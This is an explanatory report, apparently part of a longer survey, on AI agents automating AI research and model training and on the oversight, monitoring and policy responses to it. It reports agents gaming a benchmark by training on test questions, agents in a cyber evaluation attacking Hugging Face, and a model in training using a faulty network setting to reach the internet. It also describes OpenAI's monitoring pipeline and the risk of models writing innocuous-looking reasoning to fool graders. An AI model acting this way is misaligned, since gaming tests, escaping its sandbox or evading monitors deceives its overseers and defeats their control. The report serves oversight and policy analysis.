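PostTrainBench gives agents a score to improve, but researchers often work without one. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a test of that kind of work, based on two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, agents received the central question, six days to work on it and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the researchers who had written the paper graded the result. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but they made no substantial progress on either question, and the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers.

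Two papers are a small sample, and the graders had their own answers in mind, which could have led them to judge a different approach harshly. But they knew the questions better than any outside reviewer, and their criticism that the papers lacked substantial progress was about more than style.

Agents did much better on a research problem with a clear measure of success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested how well they could reduce ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in language models, such as deception and flattering the user. The agents proposed training methods and data to improve a model's scores on several safety tests at once while largely preserving its general ability. Their best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

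Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to design a method for the same tests, and the agents' best methods outperformed theirs. The comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had only one attempt, while the agents could try many methods and were judged on the best. The result shows that agents can find good methods by trial and error when each trial is scored, but not that they had better ideas than the researchers. However, starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve their results.

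Many research questions have no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much AI safety work consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so an agent could reach convincing conclusions with errors that neither people nor other agents notice.

### What AI companies report

Companies train far larger models than those in these tests, with far more people and computers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that benchmarks may not reflect how much of the real work AI has taken over. It proposes other measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital. So far, most available figures come from the companies themselves.

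One of Anthropic's measures is a benchmark in which Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make it run faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times in April 2026. These figures measure how fast the code runs, not how good the trained model is. They also don't mean that Anthropic can train its own models 52 times faster, because its engineers have presumably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from the code that trains those models.

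Anthropic's broader measure is an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work was at this level in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or higher, where the AI at least does large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no area of work at AL5.

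Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records, such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI systems evaluate work done by AI is risky.

Agents can also do a share of the work without replacing any human work. If the staff did as much as before and agents did an extra 35% on top, the agents' share of the total would be 0.35 / 1.35, or 26%. Agents at Anthropic probably replace some human work and add some new work, and the index can't separate the two.

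OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so this is roughly one agent running around the clock for each researcher at work. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* rightly treats the figure as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not of how many researchers they could replace.

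OpenAI's figures on human help are more informative. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The company adds that more complex tasks need more steering, so multi-day tasks presumably need more. An AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and the success rates leave out tasks whose outcome it could not determine. Very little of the text that the agents produced was high-level planning.

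Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI's computing capacity grew a lot over the same period, so agents may explain only part of the increase. Requests in one of the main technical support channels fell, which fits reports from staff that agents are good at fixing problems with research software.

### Faster work and faster progress

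A large speed-up in one part of the work can have a small effect on the whole. If agents make a share *p* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ( (1 − *p*) + *p*/*k* )

Speeding up half of the work 52-fold (*k* = 52, *p* = 0.5) makes the whole process only 1.96 times as fast. This relation is called Amdahl's law, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an example at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. Agents could relieve that bottleneck by also reviewing code, but people would then check less of it themselves.

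The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the report Anthropic published with the model in September 2026, is consistent with this arithmetic. It found no sustained doubling of progress due to AI, which does not rule out a smaller gain. Any such estimate depends on a guess about how fast progress would have been without AI.

METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, criticised Anthropic's earlier evidence on the subject in a review of the company's February 2026 risk report. It concluded that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions. METR also objected that Anthropic's argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

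Faster progress could in turn produce better agents, which would speed up progress again. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models this loop with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. Suppose that 1% better AI leads to 0.8% more research, and 1% more research leads to 0.5% better AI. The product of the two elasticities is 0.4, so a 10% improvement in AI leads to a further 4%, then 1.6%, and the total levels off at about 17%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the one before, and progress would keep accelerating.

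Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and its inputs are uncertain for the same reasons as the companies' figures. Controlled experiments have not yet shown a model training an improved successor to itself. Gao and colleagues used their fine-tuned models to improve smaller ones and left that step to future work.

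### Agents and weight prediction compared

Agents can handle a much wider range of training jobs than GHN-3, which is tied to one dataset and a fixed list of operations. An agent can work with any model and data it can load, and it can often fix problems such as a missing file or a run that takes too long. However, every target model in PostTrainBench already had useful weights, which took its makers far more than ten processor-hours to produce. GHN-3 supplies weights for networks that have none, so the two kinds of system have rarely been tested on the same task.

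An agent also costs money for every model it trains, whereas most of GHN-3's cost comes once, in its own training. The best GHN-3 took 56.8 processor-days to train, as much processor time as about 136 of PostTrainBench's ten-hour jobs, without adjusting for the newer processors those jobs used. After that, each prediction takes about a second. For each agent job, Rank and colleagues estimate up to $30 in processor time, and their figures for Opus 4.6 work out at another $21 to $27 in language-model fees. Training the language model cost far more than training GHN-3, but its developers can spread that cost over all its other uses.

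With GHN-3, people choose the design and the dataset, train the predictor and do any fine-tuning. An agent does the fine-tuning and chooses much of the data, while people still set the goal and decide how to measure success. They also have to check how the agent got its score, because it could have trained on the test questions. GHN-3 doesn't need this check, since at prediction time it takes in only a graph and outputs numbers.

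## What happens to human oversight when AI systems do the training?

Oversight of training is people's ability to see, understand, correct and stop what happens while a model learns. Weight prediction weakens it because the target network has no training history. With a learned optimiser, the history exists but is harder to interpret. An agent that trains a model can produce a complete record that is too long for anyone to read. In all three cases, people can still test the finished network. Experiments have shown some specific ways oversight can fail, but most of the larger worries are inferences from these results.

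### What people can check in ordinary training

Engineers who train a network with gradient descent can examine the data, objective, code, settings, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and final test results. For the day-and-night network, the data are the labelled photographs and the checkpoints are the successive values of *w*.

Each check finds different faults. Someone who looks through the photographs may find night scenes labelled "day". The loss can't reveal these errors because it is calculated as if every label were correct. Checkpoints show when a problem began. If a network starts to fail on one kind of photograph after step 40,000, engineers can return to the copy from step 39,000, remove the data responsible and continue from there. They can also stop a run whose loss no longer falls.

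Even when people run the training, they don't fully understand the network it produces. A checkpoint of ResNet-50 is a list of 24 million numbers, and an engineer who has all of them still can't say why the network mistakes a particular frog for a cat. AI-run training should therefore be compared with human-run training as it is now, a process that people can watch and interrupt but only partly explain.

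### Which checks each route removes, moves or keeps

| Check | Weight prediction | Learned optimiser | Training agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Moves to the predictor's training | Stays | Stays, but the agent may choose or write the data |
| Objective | Moves to the predictor's training | Stays | People set the goal, and the agent often picks the loss |
| Code | Moves to the predictor | Stays, but a network replaces the update rule | Stays, but the agent writes it |
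| Settings | Move to the predictor's training | Some disappear into the optimiser | Stay, but the agent chooses them |
| Checkpoints | Disappear for the target | Stay, but are harder to interpret | Stay if the agent saves them |
| Final tests | Stay | Stay | Stay, but the agent may have trained on the questions |

People can oversee a weight predictor's training as they would any other. They choose its images and architectures, write its loss, and can stop it at any point during the week it takes to train GHN-3. The trained predictor then produces the target network's weights in about a second. Nobody can interrupt this step halfway, and the target has no earlier version to go back to, so people can find problems only during the predictor's training or by testing the finished network.

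A flaw in the predictor may also affect every network it produces. Suppose training goes seriously wrong 5% of the time. If a company trains ten networks separately and the failures are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one network is flawed and almost no chance that all ten are. If one predictor with the same 5% risk supplies all ten, there is a 95% chance that every network is sound and a 5% chance that every one is flawed. The average number of flawed networks is the same, but a company that uses several networks to catch each other's errors loses that protection.

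No experiment has traced a hidden fault from a graph hypernetwork into the networks whose weights it predicts. The closest evidence is that ImageNet classifiers with GHN-3's weights made many of the same mistakes, but that was an ordinary loss of accuracy. Separately trained networks can also share faults if they learn from the same images. Once someone finds a flaw that came from the predictor, the developers can fix it quickly by correcting the predictor and generating all the weights again. Only people who have already fine-tuned a predicted network would have to repeat the fine-tuning.

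Weight prediction makes it easier to check a company's claim about how it made a network. GHN-3 always gives the same architecture the same weights, so an inspector who has the predictor can generate the network again and compare it with the company's version. To check an ordinary training run this way, the inspector would have to repeat the whole run, and would probably get different weights unless the engineers had fixed every random choice.

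Engineers using a learned optimiser still have the data, the loss and the step-by-step history, but they rely on habits suited to hand-designed optimisers. VeLO's loss can rise partway through a good run, so stopping whenever the loss rises would end some good runs, but waiting would let some bad ones continue. VeLO also lets people adjust only the number of steps. Celo2 gives them back the step size, which they can use to control training.

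Agents can leave the fullest record, because their commands, outputs and written reasoning can all be logged, which is more than most human engineers write down. But people may not have time to read it all. If a person needs an hour to check eight hours of agent activity, OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday would mean 3.1 hours of reading a day for each researcher. With ten times as many agents, it would be 31 hours a day, so people would have to read a sample or have other AI systems read the logs.

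### One black box predicting another

Petar Veličković, the DeepMind researcher who praised GHN-2's energy savings, also told Quanta Magazine in 2022 that if hypernetworks became the standard way to set weights, one black box would be predicting the weights of another, and nobody could explain a mistake. He called this "a warning sign" rather than a weakness, since people can't explain most mistakes of ordinary networks either.

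When a trained network misreads a photograph, the cause may lie in its data, its settings or its design. Predicting the weights adds another possible cause, which is how the predictor processed the design. Some of these causes can be found. Knyazev and colleagues, for example, traced EfficientNet-B0's poor start to a single activation function by replacing it and training again. This method could explain a network's low overall accuracy, but not why it misread a particular image, which is the kind of explanation Veličković had in mind. His warning is an inference about a future in which many people depend on such predictors. The tests of GHN-2 and GHN-3 measured accuracy and did not compare how easy the mistakes are to explain.

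A hypernetwork can also produce networks that are easier to understand than trained ones. In *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) used one to generate small networks that compute the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of their 16 inputs. Each network has 48 hidden units and one output. The hypernetwork's training objective combines the usual loss with a measure of how complex the generated weights are, and a constant *β* sets how much simplicity counts.

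Liao and colleagues drew the generated networks as diagrams and recognised three methods of calculation. They had expected only one of them, which relies on the fact that

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. It needs two hidden units for each number, or 32 in all. The most common method was one they had not expected:

sum of |*x*| = 2 × (sum of ReLU(*x*)) − (sum of *x*)

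For the numbers 3 and −2, this gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, which is correct. It needs one hidden unit for each number and one more for the total, so 17 units are enough. The generated networks nearly always implemented it imperfectly. The remaining method is a rough approximation made of many randomly oriented curves.

Liao and colleagues got a lower loss when they trained the same architecture with Adam, but they could only hypothesize about how that network works. In this test, people gave up some accuracy to get a network they could understand.

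They also generated networks from copies of the hypernetwork saved at different points in its training. The rough approximation always came first, and in some runs one of the more exact methods later replaced it. A predicted network has no training history of its own, but people can recover part of one by using the saved copies to see what the predictor would have produced at each stage. GHN-3's developers could do the same with its checkpoints.

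The task is tiny, though, and people already know what the right answer looks like. Liao and colleagues attribute the readable weights to the pressure for simplicity, and GHN-2 and GHN-3 have nothing comparable beyond GHN-3's light penalty on large weights. They mostly treated the hypernetwork itself as a black box, except in a test where they removed the part that can pass on stored information. The hypernetwork still generated working networks in some cases, which suggests that it had learned a general method instead of storing one arrangement of weights. The result therefore answers half of Veličković's worry by showing that a generated network can be readable even if its generator is not.

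### Traits that pass through unrelated data

When agents write training data for other models, people can read the data and remove bad examples. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, a reader would find nothing to remove. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the experiment. A language model, the teacher, is prompted to have a trait, such as an obsession with cats. It then continues sequences of numbers like 845, 778, 982, without ever mentioning cats. The researchers fine-tune another model, the student, on these sequences alone. The student sometimes acquires the trait, and may then name the cat as its favourite animal or start its answers with "Purrfect!"

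Cloud and colleagues found the effect when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the base models differed. A network with two weights shows why the starting point could matter. Let

output = *w*₁ × *x*₁ + *w*₂ × *x*₂

and let teacher and student both start with *w*₁ = *w*₂ = 0.5. The teacher acquires a trait that raises its *w*₁ to 1.5, which is most visible for the input *x*₁ = 1, *x*₂ = 0. The student then trains on a different input, *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, for which the teacher's output is 2 and its own is 1. One step of gradient descent with *α* = 0.1 raises both of the student's weights to 0.7. Its output for the trait input rises from 0.5 to 0.7, towards the teacher's 1.5, although the student never trained on that input.

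If the student starts with *w*₂ = 2 instead, its output for the training input is 2.5, which is too high. The same step lowers both weights by 0.1, and the output for the trait input falls to 0.4, further from the teacher's. A language model is far more complicated, so the example shows only how shared starting weights can let a trait pass from teacher to student.

The effect appears reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Cloud and colleagues also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, and Schrodi and colleagues found it in Google's Gemma-3-4B. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to fine-tuning with LoRA. If that is right, fine-tuning all of a model's weights would avoid the problem. But OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check this explanation on the models where the effect is most reliable.

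The subliminal learning experiments show that a trait researchers induced on purpose can pass to a student model through data that looks harmless. This suggests, but does not establish, that an agent could pass on a dangerous trait nobody had noticed. Such a transfer is most plausible when a model trains on its own text, as SEAL does, or when a company has one model write data for another model from the same base. An agent based on Claude that writes examples for Gemma does not share a base with it. GHN-2 and GHN-3 learn from labelled images rather than another model's text, so subliminal learning is not direct evidence about weight prediction.

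### Automated checking

AI systems can read logs much faster than people can. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes how OpenAI expanded its use of AI systems to monitor its models in August 2026. Small classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which check the model's actions, any available reasoning and the sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to get around safeguards. The system adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

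The division into two stages makes sense because violations are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 contains a violation, and a classifier catches 99% of violations but also flags 1% of harmless sessions. In a million sessions, it would correctly flag 99 and wrongly flag about 10,000, so only about one alert in a hundred would be real. People could not investigate all these alerts thoroughly. A second automated stage can remove most of the false ones, though it can also remove a real one by mistake.

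OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't, so a human decision can take up to an hour. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can stop the output of its research models within 35 seconds of a command. It is built into the system that runs the models, so it works even on jobs that researchers set up without a shutdown mechanism.

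Automated checking works well only if the model's behaviour reveals what it is doing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) calls this monitorability. A model that writes in its reasoning that it intends to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI reports that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable.

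In PostTrainBench, where AI agents run the training, an automated checker caught several agents that had trained on the test questions, but nobody knows how many it missed.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI paused training at least twice in 2026. In July, agents in one of its cyber evaluations attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. On 20 September, a model in training used a faulty network setting to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, IT之家 reports.

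The models that misbehaved in these incidents were being trained or tested, not training other models. The pauses still show that a company can stop training after its safeguards fail to prevent a problem. Since then, OpenAI has trained frontier models without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models look for weaknesses in the closed environment by trying to break out of it.

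On 28 September OpenAI proposed a more systematic approach, in which developers would have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement-learning run before continuing it, ideally as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, and traces them to safety-critical industries. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* names aviation and nuclear power as examples. It calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

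OpenAI's version applies to training instead of deployment. Several of the guidelines correspond to the checks that people have in ordinary training:

- For data, engineers would use agents to find faulty training tasks and would also review datasets by hand.
- For the record of what happened, they would store agents' transcripts in a form that nobody can alter afterwards, such as write-once storage.
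- For stopping, a run would pause automatically if nobody responded to a high-priority alert in time.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* mentions another guideline, under which automated graders would not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If graders scored the reasoning, a model could learn to write reasoning that looks harmless, and monitors would lose one of their best sources of information.

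The guideline most relevant to AI-run training concerns misaligned models, which do not act as their developers intend. Such a model may already have written training data for other models or graded their answers. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that developers should be able to identify all of these uses easily, so that they can remove the effects if necessary. This would help in a case like the cat experiment, where nobody can see the trait in the numbers, because a developer who knows which model wrote the numbers can discard them all.

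The guidelines also let people block a training run. A member of another team would look for gaps in the safety case and write a dissent report, which the training team would have to answer. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that senior reviewers, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would then examine the case, and any one of them could veto the run. Auditors would get enough access to check the case's claims.

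The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the plan but would like people at more levels, including the board and technical staff, to have veto rights. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if safeguards stop it. This would matter for AI-run training, since failed attempts may be the earliest warning people get. In his view, even the complete list would not be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI.

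By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not apply to an agent that fine-tunes a small model on examples, as most agents in PostTrainBench did.

### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

OpenAI's senior reviewers can stop the company's training, but they also work for the company. Anthropic has let some outsiders see its work more closely but has not given them a veto. In September 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this commitment as voluntary and unilateral.

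The access began in October with six people from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architectures. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly object to without revealing what they cover.

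Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a supervised bank, Anthropic chooses who evaluates it, and Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to the evaluators' independence.

A separate METR study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to withhold details that could speed up other developers. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that publishing the details would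 give other companies a plan for going faster. This secrecy could slow AI-run training elsewhere, but it could also prevent outsiders from judging how well people control such training at Anthropic.

### Limits on AI systems that build their successors

In his November essay, Amodei proposes requiring developers to wait before using a powerful new model to help build more advanced ones. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that the wait could last 60 to 90 days. People could use that time to test the new model before its work affected the next. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic planned to try a 14-day wait on its own.

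A wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model is allowed to help build the next one would change how Anthropic builds models, while a 14-day wait would mostly add time for tests. Three of Anthropic's unreleased models finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, which is a new model every month or two. At that pace, the next model would often finish training before a 60- to 90-day wait ended, whereas a 14-day wait would still leave the previous model several weeks to contribute.

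Anthropic also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company wanted to improve security and alignment first, and that no particular incident prompted the delay. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), smaller-scale research continued in the meantime.

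Other limits depend on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists AI self-improvement among the abilities the company tracks and sets two thresholds for it. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. The second requirement matters more here, because a company could use an unreleased agent to train other models for months. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening today and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe.

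Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the increase to AI. People still controlled the process. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who reads the report and the policy as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis.

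On 30 November OpenAI proposed thresholds for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026) reports that the first would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. That would tie permission to build stronger models to people's ability to oversee them. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits.

### What the law requires

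Nearly all of these measures are voluntary. OpenAI chose to pause training, and it wrote its own guidelines for safety cases, which it can change. Anthropic set the lengths of its waiting period and its delay, and it committed unilaterally to outside evaluators. Clubic mentions binding agreements, but those apply to METR's team. OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators.

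The published safety frameworks have somewhat more force, because California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish one and comply with it, although each company writes its own and can revise it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under this law and under the EU AI Act. It applies to models that OpenAI has deployed externally, and covers internal use only in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around oversight. It may therefore not cover an agent that trains other models inside the company.

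Amodei argues that only law can ensure widespread compliance. His proposals would let government block the training or use of a model that exceeds certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Greg Casar, a Democratic member of Congress, thinks this isn't enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. None of these proposals was law at the start of December 2026.

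### Compute thresholds if weights were cheap to predict

The EU AI Act and California's act both use the amount of computing in a model's training to decide which models they cover. As enacted, the EU act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's act applies above 10²⁶, counting later fine-tuning. These thresholds rest on the assumption that powerful models need a lot of computing to train.

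Weight prediction does not undermine that assumption today. An A100 processor does about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at full speed, so the 56.8 processor-days used to train the best GHN-3 come to at most 1.5 × 10²¹ operations, less than 1/6,000 of the EU's figure. The image classifiers GHN-3 produces are also far less accurate than trained ones. A language model that started from LoGAH's predicted weights still needed full training.

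The following is therefore hypothetical. Suppose that someone built a predictor whose weights were as good as trained ones, even for powerful language models. Let the legal limit be 1 unit of computing, an ordinary training run 2 units and the predictor's training 50 units, and let people use the predictor to make 100 models. Whether the law would cover those models would depend on how regulators count:

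| What counts towards the limit | Units per model | Models above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Only the prediction | almost 0 | none |
| All of the predictor's training | 50 | all 100 |
| An equal share of the predictor's training | 0.5 | none |

If regulators counted only the compute used for the prediction, every predicted model would fall below the law's limit, although each would be as powerful as a model the law now covers. Dividing the predictor's training compute among its models would have the same result, and each model's share would shrink as more were generated. Counting all of that compute towards each model would cover the powerful models, but also any small, harmless model from the same predictor. Regulators could instead apply the limit to the predictor itself and make its developer responsible for what it can generate. That would work while few organisations could afford to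 train a predictor, but it would be hard to enforce after someone had released one publicly, as Knyazev and colleagues did with theirs.

Learned optimisers would cause a milder version of this problem. If a better update rule halves the number of training steps, a developer can reach the same ability with roughly half the computing, as with any other gain in efficiency. The thresholds mostly still work when agents do the training, because agents use gradient descent to train other models and that computing still counts towards the thresholds.

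A limit based on ability would not depend on how a developer obtained the weights. OpenAI's November proposal moves toward such a limit, with perplexity as its main measure alongside other tests. But InfoCom reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI used internal code to calculate the values it published, so outsiders can't verify them.
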